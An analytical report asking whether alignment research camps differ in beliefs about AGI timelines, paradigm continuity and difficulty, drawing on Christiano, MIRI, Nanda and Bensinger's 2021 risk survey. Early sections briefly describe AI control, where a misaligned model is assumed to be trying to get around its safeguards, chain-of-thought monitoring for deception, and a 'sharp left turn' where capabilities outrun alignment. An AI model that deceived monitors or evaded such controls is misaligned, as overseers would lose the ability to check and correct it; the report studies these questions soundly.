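# Do alignment research camps differ in their beliefs about AI timelines and difficulty?

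## The claim, the camps and the beliefs in question

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers or users intend. The worry behind it comes from how developers build modern AI. They adjust the parameters of a large neural network by gradient descent, a long run of small corrections that each raise the network's score on training examples, rather than writing goals into the system. A network can score well for the wrong reasons and then behave badly in new situations. In *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, the interpretability researcher Nanda (2021) compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who use birth control.

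Some researchers who share this worry train today's language models to behave better, while others prove theorems about idealised reasoners that nobody could build. A common explanation for this difference is that the first group expects powerful AI soon, built much like today's systems, and thinks alignment is manageable, while the second expects new kinds of AI or a much harder alignment problem.

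### Two ways of drawing the camps

In this report, a camp is a group of alignment researchers who use similar methods. Researchers in the same camp may have different employers or beliefs, so the question is whether beliefs about AI timelines and difficulty differ between camps.

The older division is between prosaic and foundational work. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. *What is prosaic alignment?*, on the introductory website AISafety.info, defines it by the assumption that developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most cognitive work) without any fundamentally new idea about what intelligence is. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer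 people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Most of the field's staff now do this sort of work. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, put the number of people adjusting models' outputs in this way at more than 500 full-time equivalents in 2025, "in some sense".

Foundational research is about the basic theory of agents, goals and reasoning, and aims at results that hold however an AI is built. The best-known organization doing this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. One problem in this research is logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it knows, so it can't be used to estimate how likely it is that a distant, uncomputed digit of pi is 7. Real reasoners face such questions all the time.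 For instance, an AI designing its successor has to judge what a program will do without running it in every situation. A good theory of such judgments would apply to neural networks and to kinds of AI not yet invented.

The other division concerns how much a method has to withstand. A worst-case standard requires a method to work in every case that its designers have not ruled out, while an average-case standard requires it to work in the cases they think likely. Arb Research labels the agendas in its review by these standards, with "pessimistic" in between. It labels AI control worst-case. Control researchers assume that a model is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safeguards, and they look for ways to get useful work from it anyway, such as having a weaker, trusted model check its code and send the most suspicious pieces to a person. Arb Research labels chain-of-thought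 monitoring "average". Monitors look for signs of deception in the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, which works only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

These two divisions cut across each other. Control is a worst-case agenda that people pursue on ordinary language models, so someone who works on it is prosaic under one division and worst-case under the other. The same is true of reverse engineering, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, which Arb Research also marks as worst-case. A generalization like "the pessimists do theory" leaves out the many people who hold today's models to a very strict standard and write no theory.

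Buck Shlegeris's essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for adopting a worst-case standard, only some of which are pessimistic forecasts. One reason that is a forecast is that if a misaligned AI is searching for a hole in your safeguards, you should expect it to find any that exists. Cryptographers have a different reason for assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe that anyone usually does, but a scheme that survives a constant eavesdropper will also survive an occasional one. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with the neatest way of dividing the reasons, which is to ask when you should believe that things will go badly and when you should concentrate on the worlds where they do. A researcher's method alone does not show which of these questions they were answering.

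### Timeline, paradigm continuity and difficulty

Nanda names four beliefs as the biggest sources of disagreement that affects what people work on. Three of them carry most of the explanation.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI arrives. People usually report only the median, the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely. Two researchers who both answer 2035 may still disagree about how likely AGI is to come next year or to take until 2080, and someone planning research could reasonably care more about those early and late possibilities than about the median.

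Paradigm continuity is the assumption that AGI will come from methods much like today's, such as large neural networks trained by gradient descent. Nanda frames the question as whether the field has already found all the key insights or still lacks some. This belief is hard to measure. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four people who were fairly optimistic about AI safety, and Rohin Shah, one of the four, summarised the conversations in the Alignment Newsletter. Adam Gleave, another interviewee, thought it 10–20% likely that AGI would come only from small variations on current techniques, and 40–50% likely that researchers at the time could understand a PhD thesis describing AGI without too much work. Either figure could be used to measure belief in paradigm continuity, but the second is at least twice the first.

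It is also easy to confuse with approximate continuity, the assumption that capabilities make no large jumps when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. Approximate continuity is the fourth belief on Nanda's list, where it is called "sharpness of takeoff". Capabilities could jump or improve smoothly whether or not AI keeps using today's methods.

Difficulty is how much work, and what kind, it would take to align very capable AI. *How hard a problem is alignment?* measures the amount in person-years, a useful unit because it doesn't depend on a date, and guesses that alignment is harder than making steam engines safe was and probably less hard than the Apollo program. Two people could agree on the number of person-years but disagree about the kind of work, with one expecting experiments and the other expecting mathematics that does not exist yet. They could also mean different problems.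 According to a passage in *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, most people who talk about difficulty mean the difficulty of the problem we need to solve, which depends on how capable an AI the world ends up needing, and not how hard alignment "ultimately" is. A survey that just asks "how hard is alignment?" will collect answers to both questions.

One person can hold these beliefs in any combination. In an interview, for example, Shah gave a very rough 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, a 30–40% chance that it would use "essentially current techniques" (a phrase Shah called obnoxiously hard to define), and about a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe without extra effort by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Shah raised the last estimate to 70%, with much more uncertainty, if capabilities jumped.

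### Why a risk estimate is a poor measure of difficulty

Surveys seldom include a good question about alignment difficulty, but they often include one about what people in the field call p(doom), a person's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent). This is a natural stand-in for difficulty, since someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible will probably give a high number, but a high number doesn't imply that the person thinks alignment is that hard.

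Estimates of AI risk depend on timelines, politics and misuse as well as on how hard alignment is. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the work is about 10–20% done and judges that the field is not on track to finish by the time its author expects superintelligence. If superintelligence came thirty years later than that, the risk would be lower, though the problem would be just as hard. In the newsletter's account, Paul Christiano, another of the four interviewees, thought that the case for AI risk was not yet very compelling, so better arguments might still persuade people to coordinate and leave dangerous systems unbuilt. MIRI's researchers thought that the case was already compelling, and so had less reason to hope that more argument would help. That disagreement alone would have given them different risk estimates. Misuse adds to the risk as well, because a perfectly aligned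 system does what its operator intends, which may be something terrible.

Three of the four interviewees gave a number near 10%, but each number measured something different. Shah's was the probability of catastrophe described above. Christiano's was the share of the future's expected value lost to AI risk. Gleave's was the probability that alignment is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests, where any design without a mathematical foundation is unsafe. Only Gleave's figure is about difficulty, but a reader could easily mistake all three for estimates of the same risk.

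### The explanation as three premises

Nanda states the belief explanation directly: beliefs about AI "often generate the high-level differences in motivation and agendas". Nanda adds that clearing up basic concepts and building the field look much better if AGI is far off, while "empirical work may look better on shorter timelines". AISafety.info also links research style to belief in paradigm continuity, explaining that prosaic research tends to be concrete and empirical "because of this assumption". Both are introductory texts, so newcomers may well read this explanation before they read any of the researchers it describes.

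The explanation packs together three premises, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. The camps hold different beliefs about timelines, paradigm continuity or difficulty.
2. Those beliefs give a reason to prefer one method over another.
3. Researchers chose their method because of those beliefs.

To test whether the camps differ in belief, you need each person's method and beliefs, and you need the full spread of answers. Suppose the typical foundational researcher expects AGI eight years later than the typical prosaic one, and answers within each camp range over forty years. The camps then differ, but knowing someone's camp tells you very little about their timeline. Small samples are also a problem. If foundational researchers make up one in twenty of the field, a survey with a hundred replies will contain about five of them, and the result will depend on which five replied.

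Reviewers' descriptions of an agenda cannot replace data on what its researchers believe. Arb Research gives a long list of assumptions behind the work of adjusting models' outputs, including that language models might scale to AGI, that progress is generally smooth, and that the relevant capabilities are harder than alignment. The list is a good account of what would have to be true for the work to succeed, but an engineer may do the work while doubting half of these assumptions. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and nobody polled the 500 people doing the work.

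Whether a belief gives a reason to prefer a method is partly a matter of argument about expected value, that is, about where an hour of work would help most. Shlegeris observes that people who put p(doom) well below 50% often study scenarios that are worse than they expect, so optimists can end up doing research that looks pessimistic. The question can also be tested empirically by asking the same researchers what work they would fund if AGI arrived in 2030 by today's methods, and then what they would fund if it arrived in 2060 by unknown ones. Because each person answers both questions, differences between people don't affect the comparison.

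The claim that researchers chose their method because of their beliefs is the hardest to check. Shorter timelines among prosaic researchers would fit the claim, but they would fit equally well if people with machine-learning degrees went into prosaic work because they could do it and then picked up their colleagues' timelines, or if short timelines were common at the companies with the most jobs. Only evidence of whether researchers changed their beliefs before they changed their methods can begin to separate these explanations. Nanda also cautions in the overview that researchers often agree on how to proceed with interpretability and other work that looks good under many assumptions "while having wildly different motivations".

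The ideal test would be a single survey that asks the same people about method, timeline, paradigm continuity and difficulty every year or two. It would classify people's methods by what they worked on in the past year, since labels such as "prosaic" also signal loyalty to a camp. It would use one definition of AGI and ask for at least two points on the timeline, such as the years by which people see a 10% and a 50% probability of AGI. It would ask how much work alignment will take and what kind, with a separate question about risk. Ideally it would start with students or people in their first fellowship, because the answers of someone who has spent six years in a camp can no longer show what brought them there. It would also have to keep surveying people who leave the field, since they may be the very people whose beliefs changed.

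### Employer as a substitute for camp

Without that, analysts often sort people by employer, because it is a single question with a factual answer. Nanda found the field itself messy and hard to categorise, and expected others to consider the overview's categories "reasonable but controversial". For some organisations, employer has also been a rough guide to method. Nanda wrote that in 2021 MIRI's staff mostly did conceptual work, while much of the safety work at industry labs went into aligning large language models.

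At the big companies, an employer can't stand in for a camp. Arb Research names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those working on AI control, its clearest example of a worst-case agenda, but it also says most labs have teams that adjust outputs under average-case assumptions. Averaging the beliefs of one company's staff therefore mixes the camps being compared. Arb Research also warns against treating OpenAI as a single agent, and quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on researchers: "they're going to work on what they're going to work on."

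Grouping researchers by employer brings in other differences as well. A company chooses whom to hire, its staff talk to each other every day, and people who think its project reckless mostly don't apply. Any of these could produce a gap in beliefs between two employers' staff, even if method played no part. In 2021 Nanda had just started as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic; by 2025 Arb Research listed Nanda among the staff of Google DeepMind, still under interpretability. A survey that sorted by employer would have put Nanda in a new group, though the method had stayed the same.

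## Why a belief about AI would favour one kind of research

Beliefs about AI can explain the camps only if they give researchers a reason to prefer one method over another. Paul Christiano gave such a reason for prosaic work in 2016, and MIRI researchers have explained in several texts why they expect that work to fail. Their beliefs do influence their choices, but less directly than "expects AGI soon, therefore trains language models" would suggest.

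### Christiano's case for prosaic work

Christiano argued that in 2016 a programmer could already write code that might become a superhuman agent, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. The code would probably use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions. But nobody could write code that would make such an agent pursue what people want, rather than a score that a computer can easily calculate. The alignment proposals of the time were research projects of unknown length. Building AGI would not shorten them much, assuming developers got there without learning anything fundamental about intelligence.

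Christiano gave the example of a reinforcement learner that runs a company to maximise profit. It might undercut human firms at making widgets, but it might also learn to sway government policy and manipulate people. The company's shareholders do well while they control the learner's computers and reward signal, and the law can restrain the learner while it is weak. Better AI would eventually remove both protections. Governments and companies could agree to deploy only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few who did so might overtake everyone else.

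Christiano argued that researchers need not wait until they know what AGI looks like, because alignment proposals depend only weakly on details such as a network's architecture. He also put an upper limit on how much productivity researchers lose by not knowing those details. If every possible architecture needed a completely different alignment method, and the most likely architecture had a probability of 25%, a researcher who worked on that one now would have a one-in-four chance of doing something useful. Someone who knew the architecture in advance would be certain of doing something useful, and so would be at most four times as productive.

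Christiano claimed only a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that AGI would come from known methods. He thought that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way AGI might work, could already have put 10–20% on the same family of methods. The chance of AGI from known methods counts for more because an early AGI is likelier to come from them, and Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. Part of the work would also carry over to other systems, since whatever developers eventually build will probably share some techniques with today's.

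A researcher can accept this argument without thinking that AGI from today's methods is the most likely outcome, or that alignment is manageable. If alignment is very easy, researchers could solve it quickly and move on. If aligning such systems is infeasible, Christiano wanted researchers to find that out early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination, and AI developers would probably want strong evidence before they changed course. Christiano also doubted that anyone could be confident that alignment is infeasible, since they would have to rule out every possible approach.

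### MIRI's case against it

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, a post written after a 2019 conference, lists six arguments for working on AI safety, including Christiano's, and says that a person can believe any one of them without the others. Another is that even if people knew exactly what an AI should want, they would not know, even in theory, how to make it want that. The post thanks Nate Soares of MIRI for explaining this argument, which is close to the centre of MIRI's case.

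MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), set problems such as logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection. Vingean reflection is the question of how an agent can reason reliably about a similar agent with more computing power, without simulating it. Solutions to these problems would not go straight into an AI. *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) describes the purpose as "deconfusion", or being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. The post borrows a comparison from MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined people trying to land on the Moon before anyone had Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

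MIRI's researchers hoped that a better theory would let developers explain why an AI does what it does. A simple game-playing program, for example, looks ahead and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest reply, so a person can follow the reason for each move. Nobody can explain a large neural network this way, and gradient descent does not require such an explanation. Like Nanda, Soares compares training with evolution, which produced human brains without any model of what it was doing. He wrote that even major progress on the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI was therefore looking for a replacement for gradient descent, and it did not expect the replacement to be as fast or computationally efficient as machine learning.

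In a later essay, Soares considers how other researchers' plans would fare at a "sharp left turn", the point where a system's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not. One plan is to train a second system to report what the main system knows, so that developers can detect deception early and train it away. Soares objects that the new abilities may not come from gradient descent, much as people owe their technology more to culture than to genes, and that developers may then have no quick way to correct them by training. The main system's concepts may also become unreadable, just as methods that decode the visual cortex quite well in mammals throughout evolution may fail to decode abstract thought once one animal invents language.

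In Yudkowsky's version of the case, the main problem is that developers must succeed the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. He does not think alignment is impossible in principle, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months.

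Christiano thinks the comparison with evolution shows that the problem exists but is weak evidence about how hard it is, because evolution made no effort to avoid it. Developers can deliberately train a system on situations where the goal they intend and its likely imitations would lead to different behaviour. They also may not need to instil a precise goal. Christiano compares the task to breeding an animal for docility, which is much easier than breeding it to care about one complicated thing.

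The two sides also interpret the field's lack of success differently. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano believes that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved or proved impossible within ten years, so early failures are only slight evidence that alignment is hard. Shah, who broadly shares Christiano's optimism, doubts that alignment is a clean problem, because nobody can state it without intuitive notions such as "trying to do something". According to the newsletter, MIRI thinks that prosaic alignment is probably impossible and expects trial and error to produce solutions that only appear to work.

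MIRI's own texts fit the part of the belief explanation about difficulty, but fit badly with the rest. In 2018 Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning. Soares also thought that people could reach AGI by gradient descent without understanding it, and MIRI was worried because of that possibility. So the best-known foundational group was not relying on long timelines or on a new kind of AI. It did not avoid machine learning altogether either, since its other agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) covers eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems. That agenda is meant to find solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than those of the time.

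### The decision rule

Both arguments make sense as answers to the question of where an hour of work does the most good. For a method *m*, the rule is

V(*m*) = Σ P(*f*) × G(*m*, *f*),

where the sum runs over possible futures *f*, P(*f*) is the probability of a future, and G(*m*, *f*) is the good that the method does if that future arrives. Christiano reasons in roughly this way in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where the value of alignment work depends on the share of the expected future that people lose by getting alignment wrong, multiplied by how much effort changes that share.

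Suppose that prosaic work is worth 3 units if today's methods lead to AGI and nothing otherwise, while foundational work is worth 1 unit either way. If *p* is the probability that today's methods lead to AGI, prosaic work has an expected value of 3*p* and foundational work has an expected value of 1. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3. Consider three researchers who all follow the rule perfectly:

| Researcher | Probability that today's methods lead to AGI | Worth of prosaic work if they do | Expected value of prosaic work | Expected value of foundational work | Choice |
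|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 1 | Prosaic |
| B | 90% | 3 | 2.7 | 1 | Prosaic |
| C | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | Foundational |

A and B do the same work even though they differ by 50 percentage points about the future of AI, and C is in a different camp from A despite agreeing with A exactly about that future. C might value prosaic work less for ordinary reasons, such as being a better mathematician than programmer or thinking that enough people already do it.

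MIRI's pessimism also lowers the expected payoff of prosaic alignment. A researcher who is certain that today's methods will lead to AGI, but gives prosaic alignment a one-in-four chance of being possible at all, should count its payoff as 0.75 units instead of 3. That researcher would still choose foundational work.

Small changes to the payoffs move the break-even probability a good deal. If half a unit of prosaic work carries over to other kinds of AI, as Christiano's argument suggests some of it would, the break-even probability falls from 33% to 20%. The assumption that foundational work is worth 1 unit either way is also disputable. Soares hoped that MIRI could pass on its understanding to AGI developers in time for them to use it, whereas Christiano doubted that a theory of agents would help much unless developers gave up large-scale machine learning. If foundational work is worth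 nothing when today's methods lead to AGI, the break-even probability is 25%. Shah's estimate of a 30–40% chance of AGI from essentially current techniques includes the original 33% and is above both lower figures.

Even if researchers are perfectly rational, a researcher's method is weak evidence of how likely they think paradigm continuity is. It shows only that their probability lies on one side of a threshold, and the threshold differs from person to person. If researchers all had A's payoffs and their probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average would be about 67% for prosaic researchers and 17% for foundational ones. But if nearly everyone's probability lay between 40% and 90%, the camps would barely differ in this belief, and the people doing foundational work would have chosen it because of their payoffs.

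### Betting on an unlikely future

Researcher A thinks that today's methods probably will not lead to AGI but works on them anyway as a conditional bet, because the research would help most if they did. Some researchers have told interviewers that they plan for today's methods regardless of how likely they think those methods are to lead to AGI, which would make their choice of work almost useless as a guide to their forecasts.

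*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* explains such bets through the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player knows that most of the possible draws lead to defeat and, without becoming optimistic, keeps watching for the few cards, the "outs", that could still win. The post acknowledges the risk that people with this attitude will plan around "comfortable improbabilities". Suppose someone assumes that AGI is far off, that governments will cooperate and that models will stay easy to read. If each assumption has a one in three chance of being true and the three are independent, that person is planning for a future with a probability of about 4%. The decision rule still allows that plan, but only if the work would be more than 27 times as valuable in that future as an alternative that helps equally in every future.

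### Timelines

People usually argue that short timelines favour work that will be ready soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the same decision rule and calls the payoff within a scenario its "leverage". It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look best for 2027, while recruiting students or building up a safety field in China makes more sense for the later dates.

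Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, largely because the 2027 scenario carries more risk of a few people seizing power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would exceed that ratio in the 2027 scenario, but thinks that funders have more leverage around 2035, since large sums take time to spend well. So a researcher and a funder with identical timelines could rationally prepare for different years. The estimates come from a rough research note, so the direction matters more than the exact ratio.

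Work meant for an early AGI may also keep more of its value if AGI comes late than work meant for a late AGI would if AGI comes early. A commenter on *broad timelines* expects this in most areas, which would give even people with long timelines a reason to choose work that will be ready soon.

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that slow theoretical work is also worthwhile if timelines are short, because AI systems may do alignment research themselves. An unfinished agenda would give people something to direct those systems towards, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. On this view, a theory that human researchers could not finish for decades is still worth starting a few years before AGI, even if long timelines are unlikely. The post applies this argument especially to agent foundations and decision theory,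 because interpretability and AI control could plausibly be useful soon anyway.

Commenters on the post raised good objections. One thought that the laboratories' leaders would decide which research their AI workers pursued, so an agenda those leaders did not respect would go nowhere. Another replied that outsiders could continue the work themselves if even one company sold access to a strong model. A third estimated that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of about ten. A cut that large would reverse the choice in most versions of the worked example. The same commenter worried that a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherited it.

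The same prospect also supports prosaic work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes making AI systems of roughly human ability trustworthy and then directing them at the remaining alignment problems. In its example, 10,000 copies of the best researchers run at ten times human speed and could do more in months than the field has done so far. Someone who thinks aligning superintelligence is extremely hard could accept this plan and work full time on training today's models. Soares would probably object that an AI able to solve the hard part may already have taken the sharp left turn. That objection concerns how capabilities grow, which researchers with the same timeline can disagree about.

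### What the belief explanation predicts

Google DeepMind has published a derivation of its methods from its stated beliefs, but one developer's reasoning does not show that beliefs sort researchers into camps. If they do, surveys and interviews should show most of the following:

1. Staff at organisations known for foundational work give higher risk estimates than staff at organisations known for prosaic work. This is the loosest prediction, because risk estimates also reflect politics and misuse.
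2. Prosaic researchers expect AGI sooner, and the gap is large compared with the spread of dates inside each camp.
3. The camps disagree about particular reasons why alignment may be hard, such as whether capabilities will suddenly outrun alignment. Agreement on those reasons would leave the explanation with little to say about difficulty.
4. Prosaic researchers think it more likely that AGI will come from today's methods, and very few of them think it very unlikely.
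5. People concentrate on the level of difficulty they consider likeliest. Deliberate planning for easy and hard cases together would suggest that they are weighing payoffs as well as probabilities.
6. Beliefs predict which research a person favours, and still do so among people with the same training and the same kind of employer.
7. Researchers who change their minds about timelines or difficulty then change their plans, and the change of mind comes first.

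## Risk estimates compared by organisation

If the belief explanation is right, people at organisations known for foundational work should give higher risk estimates than people at organisations known for prosaic work. The best data on this come from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. He published every reply with the names removed.

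Bensinger closed the survey eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, so people at the same organisations may think quite differently now. But nobody seems to have published a later survey that compares alignment researchers' risk estimates across several organisations.

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research institute at Oxford), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI), and Open Philanthropy (a foundation that funds AI safety work) passed it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. The figure of 117 recipients is rough. The OpenAI contact, for example, posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, asked only those who fitted the description to answer, and guessed how many fitted it. Respondents could tick a box for technical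 safety research and another for governance or strategy. They could also name their employer, but 17 of the 44 did not.

### What the two questions measure

Both questions concern the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, which covers more than human extinction. For the research question, Bensinger asked how likely this was "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". For the misalignment question, he asked how likely it was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

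The answer to the research question depends on what counts as "enough" research, and Bensinger set a very high standard. Respondents were to imagine a world that could copy human minds into computers, and so could have ten thousand top researchers work together on AI safety for 200 years of their own time before AGI arrived. The answer is the chance that our future turns out drastically worse than that world's future. Someone who thinks a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 60% likely, and that the imaginary researchers would prevent two thirds of such catastrophes, would answer 40% to the research question and 60% to the misalignment question.

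Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should answer the research question with a number near zero, however worried they are, because more research would not help. A high answer therefore suggests that the person thinks the problem is solvable but needs far more work than people will do. This is closer to a measure of difficulty than an ordinary p(doom), though it still depends on both how large the person thinks the problem is and how much work they expect people to do.

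Among people who gave single numbers, the median was 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question. The means were higher, at about 30% and 40%, because a few people gave very high answers.

### MIRI against OpenAI

The medians and ranges below are newly calculated from the anonymised replies. The means from the same replies match those Bensinger gave for each organisation in a comment on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (Bensinger, 2021).

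| Employer named | People | Research question, median | Research question, range | Misalignment question, median | Misalignment question, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 26–98% | 70% | 66–98% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 2–25% | 26% | 2–30% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 10% | 8–50% | 15% | 10–56% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 5–25% | 42.5% | 6–50% |
| CHAI | 2 | too few | 10% and 68% | too few | 15% and 63% |
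| DeepMind | 0 | none | none | none | none |
| No employer named | 16 | 20% | 3–92% | 35% | 3–95% |

The last row leaves out a seventeenth person, who answered with ranges (10–50% and 10–90%) and complained that the exercise felt pathological.

Going by Nanda's 2021 description of MIRI and the industry labs, MIRI and OpenAI are the closest the table has to a foundational group and a prosaic one. Every MIRI answer is higher than every OpenAI answer on both questions. There are 462 ways to choose five people from these eleven. If employer had nothing to do with belief, the five people from MIRI would therefore have a 1 in 462 chance of giving the five highest answers to a question. The same people answered both questions, so finding the pattern twice adds little evidence.

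On both questions, every MIRI answer was higher than every OpenAI answer. The lowest MIRI answer to the research question was 26% and the highest OpenAI answer was 25%, while the corresponding figures for the misalignment question were 66% and 30%. All five MIRI answers to the misalignment question were higher than those of all 22 people who named another employer. Randomly shuffling the employer labels would produce this result with a probability of 1 in 80,730.

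Two commenters predicted the gap between MIRI and other organisations before Bensinger released the survey results, which makes it less likely to be a chance difference picked out afterwards. On *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, one guessed a mean of 50% for MIRI on the research question and no more than 15% for any other organisation. The other guessed 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else. The actual means were 70% for MIRI and about 19% for people who named another employer, so both commenters had the order right but guessed too low for both groups.

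### Missing replies and missing employers

The calculation with 462 arrangements takes the eleven people as given. It cannot help with the 73 or so who did not reply.

Seventeen of the people who received the survey worked at MIRI, and five replies named MIRI. If nine of the other twelve would have answered the misalignment question with less than 30%, the median for all seventeen would be below 30%. That seems unlikely given what MIRI was publishing at the time, but the responses don't rule it out. People who are more alarmed may also be more willing to answer a survey about catastrophe. Bensinger warned about this and noticed that people with high estimates had left many more substantive comments than people with low ones, though he didn't know why. But MIRI was not badly over-represented, with about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the replies that named an employer.

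The people who did not name an employer are a bigger problem for this comparison. Of the 16 who gave single numbers, five put at least one answer above 70%, while none of the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI did so. The five may have been MIRI staff, in which case nearly all the extreme pessimism in the survey came from one small organisation. Or they may have worked elsewhere and not wanted to be identified as the person at their company who gave an answer as high as 92%.

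If all five of these people worked at OpenAI, it would no longer be true that every MIRI answer is higher than every OpenAI answer. But OpenAI's medians would rise only to 20% on the research question and 30% on the misalignment question, compared with 80% and 70% for MIRI. The gap would shrink more if the four people without an employer who gave the lowest answers to the misalignment question all worked at MIRI. MIRI's median for that question would fall only from 70% to 66%, but its median for the research question would fall from 80% to 26%. This second scenario is unlikely, because two of the four had ticked only the governance box.

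People who had recently left OpenAI add to the uncertainty. The form asked for "your affiliation", so they might have written OpenAI, a new employer or nothing. If some of them left because they were worried about safety and wrote nothing, their replies would be among the 17 with no employer, and OpenAI's median could be lower than it would be with them included.

Bensinger's own position may also have influenced the answers. The survey grew out of an online argument in which Bensinger had criticised someone for giving low probabilities to a class of AI risks. Some respondents had followed the argument and knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high. Bensinger listed this as a possible distortion, which could have raised everyone's estimates, along with the possibility that respondents had anchored on numbers from the argument. Nobody knows whether any such effect was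 larger among Bensinger's own colleagues.

People presumably also go to work at MIRI because they are already pessimistic, but this doesn't cast doubt on the gap between MIRI and OpenAI. If pessimists join MIRI and optimists join OpenAI, the two groups really do hold different beliefs. Survey response does cast doubt on the gap, because the groups might not differ at all if pessimists at MIRI answer surveys and optimists there ignore them.

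### Reasons for a high answer

Many respondents attached comments, which show that their estimates reflected much besides technical difficulty. The MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the 40-point difference. Even if people solve alignment, the company that builds the AI may apply the solution badly or not at all. Aligned systems may always be less capable, so that competition drives people to build unaligned ones. Finally, alignment may be impossible. The first two reasons are mostly claims about how companies behave. The third is the most pessimistic possible view of difficulty, and it lowered the researcher's answer to the research question.

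The five MIRI researchers agree more closely on the misalignment question, where their answers range from 66% to 98%, than on the research question, where they range from 26% to 98%. A lower answer to the research question doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher thinks alignment is easier. The one who answered 26% could think it is harder than the one who answered 98% does.

A respondent who named no employer answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but the world also needed a much broader set of efforts. A governance researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute thought AI developers might ignore what technical researchers told them. Five people gave a higher answer to the research question, and their reasons suggest this wasn't a mistake. One thought a massive technical effort might also prevent coordination failures, possibly including nuclear war, so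 a shortage of research could do more harm than misaligned AI would.

Some answers depended heavily on how respondents interpreted the questions. One respondent at the Future of Humanity Institute answered the misalignment question with 50%, but would have said about 15% on what seemed the most plausible narrow reading. An OpenAI respondent answered the research question with 15%, assuming that the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built AGI, but would have said about 30% if the researchers were building it themselves. Bensinger's notes did not specify which to assume.

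The estimates were also uncertain. A CHAI researcher who answered 68% and 63% wrote that a change of mood could move those figures by tens of percentage points. Ten of the 43 people who gave single numbers answered the research question with exactly 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that a 10% p(doom) inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and the cluster of answers at 10% is consistent with this.

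The MIRI gap remains despite the survey's loose wording, which adds noise and would tend to blur a difference between two groups. But the wording makes it hard to tell whether MIRI's staff are more pessimistic about alignment, about companies and governments, or about both, because the survey did not separate these.

### Setting MIRI aside

Without MIRI, very little of the pattern remains. OpenAI's medians are higher than the Future of Humanity Institute's on both questions (12.5% against 10%, and 26% against 15%), but its means are lower (13% against 19%, and 21% against 27%), so neither group is clearly more worried. If you compare each of the six OpenAI people with each of the ten from the institute on the misalignment question, the OpenAI person is more worried in 24 of the 60 pairs, less worried in 33, and equally worried in three.

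Open Philanthropy has the highest median on the misalignment question, at 42.5%, but it had only four respondents, who answered 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%. CHAI's two respondents gave very different answers.

Among the 27 people who named an employer, differences between organisations account for 58% of the variation in answers to the research question and 61% for the misalignment question. This share would be 100% if answers differed only between organisations and 0% if every organisation had the same mean. Without the five people from MIRI, it falls to 19% and 11%. Randomly assigning the remaining 22 people to groups of the same sizes would give 14% on average, so knowing where they work is of almost no use in predicting their answers.

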